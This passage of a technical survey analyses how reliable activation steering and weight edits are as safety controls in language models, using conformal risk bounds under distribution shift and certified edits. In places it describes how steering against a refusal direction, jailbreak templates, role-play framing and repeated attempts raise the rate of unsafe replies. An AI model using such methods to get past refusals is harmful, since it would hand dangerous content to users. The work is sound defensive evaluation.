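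Li and colleagues report that steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points and cut it by up to 50 points. They define the change as the success rate at a steering strength of 1.5 minus the rate without steering. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, for example, steering towards self-awareness raised the share of unsafe replies from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with a jailbreak.

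The typical change was much smaller. Without a jailbreak, most changes were below 15 points. The average size of the change across traits and strengths ranged from 1.4 to 20.6 points, depending on the model and the attack. The two extreme changes are the largest of many comparisons, each based on 100 requests, so chance has probably exaggerated them a little.

The effects of steering vectors on jailbreak success follow a pattern that chance cannot explain. Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model, defined as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Steering vectors made attacks more successful when they pointed against this direction and less successful when they pointed along it. In five of the six models, the correlation between a vector's alignment with the refusal direction and its effect on the success of one of the jailbreaks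 was between −0.92 and −0.95, but the smallest model showed no relation.

Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the average change by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore have another cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the removed part.

Steering along the refusal direction doesn't solve the problem either, because in the Qwen models it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A developer who steers for openness needs to test for side effects on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts with and without jailbreaks.

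### Edited facts in the middle of a conversation

The success of a weight edit also depends on the surrounding text. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, such as changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. They then put a sentence in front of the test prompt. They counted an edit as successful only if the next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one.

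The table lists success rates, in percent, for two editing methods. MEMIT, which is widely used, rewrites weights in the early and middle layers. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own extension of MEMIT.

| Sentence before the prompt | Llama, unedited | Llama, MEMIT | Llama, CoRE | Mistral, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 86.5 |
| Names the subject (Michael Jordan) | 1.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 | 80.1 |
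| Names the old answer (basketball) | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 | 50.5 |
| Has a word related to the old answer (FIBA) | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 | 71.0 |
| Names the new answer (soccer) | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 84.0 |

Adding a single sentence about basketball before the prompt halves MEMIT's success rate in Llama. Part of the drop may come from the strict measure, which counts an edit as failed if the reply mentions basketball, even if it also says that Jordan plays soccer. A model is likely to mention basketball again after such a sentence. But a sentence about FIBA, the basketball federation, lowers the success rate by 18 points even though it does not contain the old answer, "basketball".

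High success rates can also overstate an edit's effect. When the prompt follows a sentence about soccer, MEMIT succeeds 93.6% of the time, but the unedited model already passes the test 40.1% of the time.

Park and colleagues chose the related words because those words disturbed the edits most, so 72.7% is not an estimate for everyday conversation. In another test with Llama, they checked only the first 10 tokens. MEMIT succeeded in 92.4% of cases after random sentences and in 86.5% after sentences with a word related to the old answer. When a sentence with a related word came from the user, the rate fell to 73.9%. They suspect that chat models give particular weight to what users write.

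Edits also seem to fail more often in longer replies. With the same kind of distracting sentence, MEMIT passed in 86.5% of cases with 10-token replies and 72.7% with 50-token replies. Edited models sometimes give the new answer first and return to the old one later. Calibrating an edit on short completions would miss these failures.

CoRE computes each edit with several distracting texts in front of the fact, and penalises differences between the resulting activations. This helps, but edits still fail nearly half the time after a mention of the old answer. Another method, EMMET, had a much higher success rate in Llama after such a mention, 78.0%. But it severely damaged the model, whose accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 74.5% to 0.9%.

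### Failures that come from a poor choice of token or layer

Some apparent limits of steering are faults in how people build the vectors. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards 512 concepts. They recorded its activations on prompts with and without an instruction, such as one to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and trained another model to tell the two sets of activations apart.

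This requires choosing the token at which to read the activations. Every prompt ended with the same few tokens, including one marker that opens the header of the model's turn and another that closes the header. Earlier work used the closing marker in every layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, for each layer, the token that attends most to the added instruction. The table shows the share of concepts they successfully steered.

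| Type of concept | Opening marker | Closing marker | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Love of a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

Nearly all fears look impossible to steer when the activations are read at the closing marker, but reading them a couple of tokens earlier makes three quarters of the fears steerable. The improvement from 49.3% to 78.2% is partly due to a weak baseline, since picking the better marker for each type of concept would give an average of 73.5%. The full method also replaces the yes-or-no training labels with graded ones and selects which layers to steer, and it succeeded on about 95% of the concepts.

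Success also depended on which layers were steered. In a test with 25 concepts, steering the layers where attention to the instruction was most often significant worked much better than steering those where it was least often significant. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering all layers worked best.

These figures count concepts, so they don't measure how many prompts fail for a concept that counts as steerable. The choice of token also doesn't explain every failure. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, and for some of them they read the activation before the answer instead of at the answer. The resulting vectors were often very different, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they worked about equally well on average, and the same datasets remained difficult. All of the vectors used layer 13, so another layer might have helped.

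If no steering strength passes a calibrated test, the result applies only to the vector tested, which was built at one token and added at one layer. The developer can build another vector from a different token or layer and test it on new prompts before giving up on steering the behaviour.

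## What is left of a guarantee when deployment data differ

The bounds so far cover prompts like those in the calibration set. Suppose a developer has calibrated a vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In her calibration data, 90% of the requests are plain questions, and the steered model fails on 2% of them. The other 10% are role-play, such as a request to answer as a chemist in a novel, and it fails on 32% of those. Her failure rate is

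$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 32\% = 5\%.$$

After release, half of the dangerous requests turn out to be role-play. The model, the vector and the strength are the same as before, but the failure rate is now

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 32\% = 17\%.$$

She made no mistake in the calibration, and a larger calibration set would only have measured the 5% more precisely.

### How far the risk can rise

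The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the probability of prompt $x$ in calibration and in deployment, and $r(x)$ for the chance that steering fails on it. Then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{x:\,q(x)>p(x)} \big(q(x)-p(x)\big).$$

Only role-play becomes more common in the example, so the distance is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. The change in risk is

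$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,r(x) \le \mathrm{TV}.$$

The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and replacing $r(x)$ by 1 in the others can only increase the sum. If the calibration risk is 5%, the bound allows a deployment risk of up to 45%.

The failure rate actually rises by 12 percentage points, which is the distance (0.4) multiplied by the 30-point gap between the two failure rates. The bound must cover the case where steering fails on every added prompt and would have succeeded on every prompt that was replaced.

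A second bound uses the likelihood ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, which is 5 for role-play and 5/9 for plain questions. The deployment risk is the calibration average of $w(x)\,r(x)$, so it is at most the largest ratio times the calibration risk, which here is 5 × 5% = 25%. The table shows both bounds for different shifts, assuming the developer knows the calibration risk is exactly 5%.

| Role-play share in deployment | Actual failure rate | Bound from total variation | Bound from the largest ratio |
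|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% | 45% | 25% |
| 100% | 32% | 95% | 50% |

The total variation bound still holds when the developer chooses the strength from the calibration data. Each calibration set gives one strength, and the risk at that strength rises by at most the total variation distance between calibration and deployment data. Averaged over calibration sets, conformal risk control with target $\alpha$ has an expected loss of at most $\alpha + \mathrm{TV}$, provided the calibration prompts are independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that also covers calibration prompts from different distributions, but it sums the distances of all the prompts. With 500 prompts, each at a distance of 0.4, the sum is 200, which makes the bound uninformative because the risk cannot exceed 1.

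A developer rarely knows the distance, and when measured over whole prompts, it can be 1 even if the shift is harmless. If the application puts the date at the top of every prompt, no deployment prompt matches any calibration prompt, so the bound no longer limits the failure rate. She can compare broad types of prompt instead, as in the example, but then she must assume the failure rate within each type stays the same.

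### Reweighting the calibration prompts

A developer who knows how the mix of prompts has changed can get a much tighter guarantee than a worst-case bound. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration example by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. They assume covariate shift, which here means that the mix of prompts changes but the chance of success on each prompt stays the same.

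Take 500 calibration prompts, 450 plain with 9 failures and 50 role-play with 16. The weighted failure rate is

$$\frac{9\cdot\frac59 + 16\cdot 5}{450\cdot\frac59 + 50\cdot 5} = \frac{85}{500} = 17\%.$$

This recovers the deployment risk without a single judged reply from deployment.

The proof changes one step of the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction. Suppose someone shows us the $n$ calibration prompts and the new one in a single unordered list. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, prompt $i$ is the new one with probability

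$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)},$$

so a role-play prompt is nine times as likely as a plain one. The method then takes a percentile of the weighted scores instead of the ordinary percentile.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend this to conformal risk control. For a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises with strength, a new prompt $x$ gets the smallest strength $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,L_i(\lambda)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)} \le \alpha.$$

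The strength now depends on the weight of the new prompt. At $\alpha = 5\%$, a strength with three role-play failures and nine plain ones is acceptable for a role-play prompt, and one with four role-play failures and eight plain ones is acceptable for a plain prompt. If role-play had made up only 1% of the calibration set, each role-play prompt would have a weight of 50. A new role-play prompt would then contribute $50/550$, or 9%, by itself, which exceeds $\alpha$, so no strength could pass.

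### The price of weighting

Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few prompts. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} = \frac{500^2}{450\cdot(\frac59)^2 + 50\cdot 5^2} = 180.$$

The 500 prompts are therefore equivalent to about 180 prompts from deployment. That figure is too high for estimating the failure rate, because outcomes vary most on the 50 heavily weighted prompts. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, the same as an estimate from about 115 deployment prompts.

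To get a bound with 95% confidence, a developer can compute an exact binomial bound at 97.5% confidence for each type of prompt, then average these bounds using the new proportions as weights. The combined bound is about 25%.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings. Their target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of prediction intervals contain the true value. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% when they resampled the test data to create one. The correct weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, though it varied more between random splits.

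In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, which she can do by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from deployment, the weight is proportional to $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. This requires deployment prompts but no judgements about replies. On the wing data, the estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage with each of the two kinds of classifier tested.

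That dataset has only five input variables, yet one of the two classifiers gave about 2% of examples a 100% probability of being new. This makes their weights infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited that classifier's probabilities to between 1% and 99%. Estimating weights is much harder for text, because a flexible classifier may separate old prompts from new ones almost perfectly by some irrelevant detail and produce enormous weights.

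They also describe a way to avoid this problem when only the distribution of a simple variable shifts. If the share of role-play prompts changes but the role-play prompts themselves look the same as before, the developer needs only the ratio of the new share to the old one. The example above uses this shortcut.

Large ratios can loosen a bound even when they are rare. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. The two distributions are nearly the same, but a bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* notes that truncating large weights reduces variability but generally biases the estimate, and that a finite-sample guarantee with estimated weights also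 requires controlling the estimation error.

### When the weights fail

Weights cannot correct for prompts that never occur in calibration. Suppose 10% of the deployment prompts contain an uploaded document and the rest are split evenly between plain questions and role-play, but the calibration set has no prompts with documents. The likelihood ratio for those prompts is infinite. The calibration data give a failure rate of 17% on the other nine tenths of deployment prompts, but the rate on prompts with documents is unknown. The overall failure rate could be anything from 15.3%, if none of the prompts with documents fail, to 25.3%, if all of them do.

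A type of prompt can also be missing from the calibration set by chance. If it makes up 0.1% of the calibration distribution, a sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none. The theorem still holds, because it averages over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn, but the estimate from her sample leaves this type out.

A more serious failure occurs when the chance of success on the same prompt changes. Suppose the developer updates the model and the failure rate on role-play prompts rises from 32% to 60%, while the mix stays at 90% plain and 10% role-play. The true risk is now 7.8%, but the weighted estimate is still 5% because the mix is unchanged and all the weights are 1. More unlabelled data would not reveal the change, since it shows only in the replies.

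A new system prompt has the same effect if the developer counts only the user's message as the prompt. If she counts the system prompt too, every deployment prompt is new and the weights are infinite. Longer conversations raise the same problem, and the earlier text can matter a great deal. For example, one sentence about basketball halved the success rate of edited facts. However she defines the prompt, she has to collect new replies and have them judged.

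### Giving older prompts less weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not need to know the likelihood ratio. The developer chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration prompt, before seeing the data, according to how far she trusts it to resemble the next prompt. The method takes a weighted percentile of the scores, with a weight of 1 for the unknown new score. For independent prompts, the failure probability is at most

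$$\alpha + \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration prompt $i$ and the new prompt, including their outcomes. Since the distance includes outcomes, the bound also covers a changing chance of success.

The method suits slow drift. Suppose the distance is 0.0002 for the newest of 500 calibration prompts and grows by 0.0002 with each older prompt, reaching 0.1 for the oldest. With equal weights, the bound adds 10 percentage points to $\alpha$. If each prompt instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, the bound adds 3.8 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 196.

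Lower weights on old prompts would further reduce the addition due to drift, but would eventually leave too little calibration data to set a threshold.

These weights don't help with a sudden shift like the one to role-play. All 500 calibration prompts come from the same distribution, so none is closer to deployment than any other. A slightly sharper version of the bound adds $2\cdot 0.4 - 0.4^2 = 0.64$, for a total of 69%, which is worse than the 45% from the simple argument. The theorem's bound is looser here because it covers far more situations than this one.

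If there is no shift, the guarantee holds exactly for any fixed weights. Likelihood-ratio weights lack this protection when the ratio is estimated wrongly. In Barber and colleagues' data on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while coverage with the weighted version stayed close to the target. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same approach to risk control.

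### Preparing for a whole set of shifts

A developer who cannot predict the shift can calibrate for the worst one in a given set. Cauchois and colleagues do this for all deployment distributions within a chosen statistical distance of the calibration distribution. Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that Cauchois and colleagues' method replaces $\alpha$ with a stricter level that is safe for the whole set. The developer has to choose the size of the set because the calculation uses no deployment data.

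To keep failures below 5% under every shift with a likelihood ratio of at most 5, the failure rate on the calibration distribution must be below 1%. Showing this at 95% confidence with 500 prompts allows at most one failure, compared with 16 for a 5% limit without shift. If the shift is instead bounded by total variation distance, with a radius of 0.05 or more, a 5% limit can't be guaranteed, because the shift alone could add 5 percentage points to the failure rate.

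Changes in the mix of known prompt types are easier to protect against. If the failure rate is at most 5% on plain questions and at most 5% on role-play, it is at most 5% for every mixture of the two. The per-group guarantees described earlier therefore protect against this kind of shift, but not against new prompt types or a changed model.

### Adjusting after every reply

Gibbs and Candès take a different approach and let the threshold respond to observed failures. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working level $a_t$ and sets the threshold as if $a_t$ were the target. After each prompt it updates the level by

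$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - F_t),$$

where $F_t$ is 1 if the last attempt failed and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the value in their experiments, a failure lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.025. So it takes 19 successes to make up for one failure.

For any sequence of data whatsoever, they prove that

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T F_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

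If the level starts at 5%, the right-hand side is $191/T$, or 19 percentage points after 1,000 prompts. This sounds poor, but most of it comes from the possibility of too few failures. The level can never fall below $-\gamma$, and adding up the updates gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T F_t \le \alpha T + \frac{a_1+\gamma}{\gamma} = 0.05\,T + 11.$$

In 1,000 prompts there can be at most 61 failures, even if someone chooses the prompts to cause as many as possible.

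The proof requires that whenever the level falls below zero, the method has an option that cannot fail, so that the level rises again. A prediction set meets this requirement because it can always include every possible outcome. No steering strength is certain to prevent a failure, and leaving the model unsteered may let the failures continue. The developer could withhold the reply, which counts as a success if the loss measures only dangerous instructions.

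If 17% of replies are dangerous and no steering strength lowers that rate, the system would have to withhold replies to about 71% of requests to keep dangerous replies to an average of 5% across all requests.

The method also needs to know after every reply whether that reply was a failure. Gibbs and Candès predicted how much share prices would fluctuate, so they could check each prediction against the next day's prices. For Fannie Mae stock during the 2008 financial crisis, their adaptive intervals contained the true value close to the target 90% of the time, while a fixed method's intervals missed far too often. For steering, someone has to judge each reply. User complaints are an incomplete substitute, because people who obtain dangerous instructions are unlikely to complain. If users report only half of the failures, the method holds the reported failure rate near 5% and the true rate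 near 10%.

The guarantee covers an average over time, so all the failures may occur in one week or on one type of prompt. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, but these bound the failure rate only if that rate changes smoothly with the level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts faster by also revising past errors, but its guarantee is still only for the long run. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate keep the long-run guarantee and let the threshold settle at the right percentile when the data are stable. However, shrinking steps also make the method react more slowly to later shifts.

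### Monitoring and recalibration

The simplest response is to watch for a shift and recalibrate when one appears. A change in the mix of prompts is easy to detect because nobody has to judge any replies. For example, a random sample of 20 prompts will contain six or more role-play prompts only about 1% of the time if role-play makes up 10% of all prompts, but 98% of the time if it makes up 50%.

To detect a change in the failure rate, the developer needs replies that have been judged as successes or failures. With 100 judged replies, the developer could raise an alarm if ten or more are failures. The chance of an alarm is about 3% if the failure rate is still 5%, and about 98% if it has risen to 17%. Detecting a smaller rise takes many more replies.

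A developer who repeats this test every week should expect one or two false alarms a year. Barber and colleagues mention sequential tests of exchangeability, developed by Vovk and others, that allow for repeated looks at the data. These tests can raise an alarm but give no guarantee for the prompts that follow it. The old guarantee also no longer applies between the shift and the alarm, so the developer needs a safe fallback for that period.

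Recalibration needs new judged replies from deployment, and each time the threshold is updated with more labels, there is another chance that it looks valid only by luck. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a guarantee for monotone losses that holds at every calibration size at once. The guarantee also covers distribution shifts, but only if the correct weights are known.

### Prompt Risk Control

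In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) tested a guarantee for language models under this kind of shift. Their method is for choosing a system prompt rather than a steering strength, but the statistics are the same. As in Learn then Test, the developer can use the same data to identify the candidates that meet the risk limit and then to pick the most helpful of them.

The risk can be something other than an average. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues wanted at least 92.5% of a chatbot's replies to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, with 95% confidence. They compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user messages. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness missed this target on new messages, while the prompt their method chose met it.

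For covariate shift, they start with judged replies to old prompts and a collection of unlabelled prompts from deployment.

1. A classifier estimates the likelihood ratio of each old prompt, with a confidence interval.
2. The method keeps each old prompt with probability $\hat w(x)/b$, where $b$ is at least as large as the largest estimated ratio. The prompts it keeps resemble a sample from deployment.
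3. It computes an ordinary bound from the prompts it has kept.
4. It loosens the bound to allow for errors in the estimated ratios.

In the role-play example, $b$ is 5, so the second step keeps all 50 role-play prompts and one in nine of the plain ones. That leaves about 100 prompts with about 17 failures. The exact binomial bound on the failure rate is about 24% at 95% confidence, provided the developer knows the ratios and can skip the last step.

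Zollo and colleagues applied the method to a shift from ordinary chatbot conversations to red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful replies. They used 40,000 scored examples from the conversations and 38,961 unscored red-team prompts to bound the median toxicity of the replies for one fixed system prompt.

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
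| Bound that allows for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on red-team prompts | 0.00083 |

The measured value exceeds the ordinary bound by only 0.00005, so ignoring the shift would have done little harm in this case. The adjusted bound holds, but it is almost 19 times the measured value, even with tens of thousands of examples. Its two error probabilities of 5% each also reduce its confidence to 90%.

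The median can also miss successful attacks, since nearly half of the replies could be extremely toxic without changing it. For the weapons example, a developer would need a bound on the share of dangerous replies, and this experiment does not show how tight that bound would be.

### A steering threshold used on other tasks

None of the papers on activation steering discussed so far tests a calibrated guarantee on prompts from a different distribution. An experiment in *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, although it had a different purpose.

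Their own method, IDS, adapts the steering strength to each activation. They collect activations $h$ from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour and reduce them to the few dimensions in which they vary most. They then measure how far an activation lies from the centre of this group, relative to the group's spread in each direction. The strength is the largest one that keeps the steered activation within the distance that covers 95% of the group:

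$$\lambda = \max\{\lambda' : D(h+\lambda' v) \le D_{0.95}\}.$$

If no strength brings the activation that close, IDS uses the one that brings it closest.

The method has no formal guarantee, although its 95th percentile cutoff resembles a conformal threshold. Vogels and colleagues do not calibrate the distance on separate prompts, and a bound on it would have the same weakness as a bound on a probe score. The reduced dimensions also capture only 40% of the variation, so an activation can look normal by this measure but be unusual in other ways. A cautious developer might leave the model unsteered when no steering strength brings the activation into the group, since this suggests that the prompt is unfamiliar.

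For comparison, Vogels and colleagues ran a version of MERA with a difference-of-means vector instead of a probe. They calibrated its threshold only on the SMS spam task and used the same threshold on every other task. Scores are relative gains, as in the original MERA results, so −1 means that steering removed the desired behaviour from every reply that had shown it.

On multiple-choice questions about behaviour, the borrowed threshold often worked well. It failed badly in free text on the refusal task, which included harmful requests. Two Llama models scored −1 and the other four 0.01 to 0.49, compared with 0.63 to 0.99 for IDS. Some of the text was a string of broken words, and its perplexity reached 27.5, while IDS stayed below 8. In free text about hallucination, however, the modified MERA ranked slightly ahead of IDS.

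This is weak evidence about MERA's guarantee. The modified version lowered accuracy for two of the six models even on SMS spam, the task used for calibration, which suggests that the comparison left out MERA's test for abstention. The vector, the task and the form of the reply also changed, not only the prompts. Still, a developer who reuses a threshold calibrated on short classification answers for free text risks this kind of collapse.

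A proper test would be easy to set up. The developer would calibrate a steering strength on one mix of prompts, change the mix in known steps, and compare the failure rate with both the original bound and the weighted one. She could then repeat the test after a model update, when the weighting should fail.

### When steering changes the prompts

Steering can itself cause a shift in the data, because each reply affects what the user writes next. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this problem in robots. Its system steers a robot by choosing among several proposed actions, and each choice changes what the robot sees at the next step, so the steps of a task are not exchangeable.

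Yuan and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks instead. A task's score comes from the step where the model gave the lowest probability to a correct option. If the tasks are exchangeable, then with the chosen probability the resulting threshold covers all steps of a new task. They collected the calibration tasks by carrying out a correct action at every step. In deployment the robot may leave this path after a mistake, but by then the task already counts as a failure.

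The same idea works for conversations with a steered model. The developer treats each conversation as one example and sets its loss to 1 if any reply fails. She has to run the conversations with the steered model at each strength she tests, with users who react to its replies. The target also becomes harder to meet, because if each reply fails independently 5% of the time, about 40% of ten-reply conversations contain a failure. To bring that down to 5%, the failure rate per reply has to be about 0.5%.

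Users may also change their behaviour because the steering works. In the calibrated mix of 90 plain questions and 10 role-play requests, steering blocks about 88 of the plain questions. If half of those users try again with role-play, there are now 144 requests, 54 of them role-play. About 19 of the 144 get dangerous instructions, so the failure rate rises from 5% to 13%.

A developer who causes the shift by her own rule may be able to calculate the weights exactly. Barber and colleagues cite work by Fannjiang and colleagues on such problems, where the analyst controls which new cases occur. The developer does not control how users react, so she has to measure their reactions after release, and again each time she changes the steering strength.

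### Users who search for failures

Some users look for prompts on which steering fails. If they send only those prompts, the failure rate is 100%, although calibration correctly put it at 5%. The total variation bound, which looked very loose for role-play, is exact here, because the distribution of these users' prompts is at a distance of 0.95 from the calibration distribution and $5\% + 95\% = 100\%$.

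A user without skill may still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each role-play attempt gets through independently with probability 32%, a user who makes five attempts has an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. A per-request guarantee gives little information about this chance. To bound it, the developer would have to calibrate on whole attacks, with a loss of 1 if any attempt succeeds.

The average failure rate can also hide users whose dangerous requests always succeed. If they send 1% of all dangerous requests, the overall failure rate rises only from 5% to about 6%, yet they may be the people the developer most wanted to stop.

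Calibrating on red-team prompts helps against attackers who behave like the red team. But Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that an attack distribution a developer could easily anticipate would not be truly adversarial.

A stronger guarantee is possible for a fixed list of attacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each calibration loss with its largest value over a known set of changes to the input, and then apply conformal risk control. With ten jailbreak templates, the developer would test each calibration request with all ten and count a failure if any succeeds. If the original requests are exchangeable and the loss is monotone, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows which of the ten will work. This method requires ten times as many judged replies, and its guarantee doesn't cover templates outside the list.

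## Proving what an edit does for every input in a region

A limit on the failure rate can still leave many failures, and a user who searches for them needs to find only one. A proof that covered every input would rule them all out. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove for small networks that an edit removes one skill and preserves another on all inputs in a stated region.

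### From a claim about every input to a search for one

Their simplest networks have one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = W_2\,\rho(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\rho$ replaces negative numbers with zero and every input lies between 0 and 1. One output belongs to skill A and another to skill B, and a positive output means that the network responds. The skills are simple rules, such as responding when the second input is above 0.5. Let $g$ be the network after the edit and $R$ a region where skill A used to respond. Removal then means

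$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad\text{for every } x \in R,$$

and preservation means that output B still has the right sign throughout its own regions.

To prove removal, Uddin and colleagues use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The solver searches for an input in $R$ with $g_A(x) > 0$. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and for any fixed on/off pattern the network is a linear function that the solver can check exactly. If no pattern allows a positive output, the skill is removed for every input in $R$. Otherwise the solver returns an input where the skill remains.

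Take an edited network with one input and the output

$$g(x) = \rho(x-0.2) - 2\rho(x-0.6) - 0.3.$$

The output is −0.3 for $x$ up to 0.2, $x - 0.5$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and $0.7 - x$ beyond 0.6. It is positive only between 0.5 and 0.7, so the skill survives there. A developer who tested only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would find no positive output and conclude that the edit had worked.

Uddin and colleagues also measure how far a claim extends beyond its region. Their certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the claim still holds after they expand the region by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. A claim that holds for a box also holds for every smaller box inside it, so they can find the radius by repeatedly halving the search range. With a range of 1 and a precision of 0.001, this takes at most 12 queries.

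In one network, the claim that skill B responds whenever the second input is at least 0.6 has a radius of 0.0961 after the edit. The proof therefore covers values of that input down to about 0.504, close to the rule's cutoff of 0.5. The solver finds a counterexample just beyond the proven range, so the limit comes from the network rather than the proof method.

### Two small transformers

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, called its embedding. Uddin and colleagues first study a transformer with two attention heads and embeddings of eight numbers. They replace the usual attention formula with simple threshold gates so that the solver can still handle the model. The skills again follow exact rules, such as checking whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks.

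The proof covers every token sequence, with any noise up to the certified radius added to the embeddings. The solver ran out of time at every size when it treated the tokens as separate choices, so Uddin and colleagues let each position hold any mixture of tokens. This larger region includes every real sequence, so a proof for it covers them too. Removing one attention head and three other units eliminated skill A up to a radius of 0.016. The model kept skill B, but the certified radius for it fell from 0.034 to 0.013.

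The method reaches its limit at small sizes. When a one-head version was widened from 8 to 12 numbers, the solver could no longer finish a query with noise within five minutes.

The usual attention formula involves exponentials and divisions, which this solver cannot represent. For a standard transformer, Uddin and colleagues use bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits through the network. In the one-input example above, $\rho(x-0.2)$ lies between 0 and 0.8, and so does $2\rho(x-0.6)$, so the output must lie between −1.1 and 0.5. The true maximum is only 0.1. The calculated limit is higher because it ignores the fact that the two terms rise together. CROWN, the version they use, reduces this problem by expressing its limits as linear functions of the input. Any claim proved from such limits is true, although the limits can be too loose to prove some true claims.

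The standard transformer has two layers and embeddings of 64 numbers. The edit blocks attention at certain positions, which reduces accuracy on skill A to chance. The proof of removal holds up to a radius of 0.0091, and an attack that searches for failures first succeeds at 0.03, so the true radius lies between the two. For the two claims about skill B, the proofs hold up to 0.0079 and 0.0098, while the attacks succeed at 0.05 and 0.1.

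These radii are tiny compared with the distance between two prompts. The smallest one-token change moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the radius for removal. Users can change tokens but cannot add noise to an embedding, and the noise in the proof is too small to turn one prompt into another. The solver's proof avoids this problem by covering all token sequences directly, but it works only for the simpler transformer.

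Scale is another obstacle, since even the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The method also requires a skill that can be defined exactly in code. Counting quotation marks meets this requirement, but there is no formula for whether a reply would help someone build a weapon. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as a proof of concept.

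### An edit that passes every test

Uddin and colleagues also prove that testing cannot replace such a proof, at least when the tester sees only outputs and chooses the inputs by a fixed rule. Their argument uses a function shaped like a narrow tent,

$$T(x) = \beta\,\big[\rho(x-c+w) - 2\rho(x-c) + \rho(x-c-w)\big].$$

The function is zero up to $c-w$, rises to $\beta w$ at $c$, falls back to zero at $c+w$, and stays there. Three hidden units can compute it.

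Any finite list of test inputs leaves gaps between their first coordinates. Place the tent in one of these gaps and let the edited network compute

$$g_A(x) = T(x_1) - \tfrac12\beta w,$$

where $x_1$ is the first coordinate. At every test input the tent is zero and the output is negative, so the skill appears to be gone. Yet the output is positive whenever $x_1$ is within $w/2$ of $c$, and $w$ can be as small as we like.

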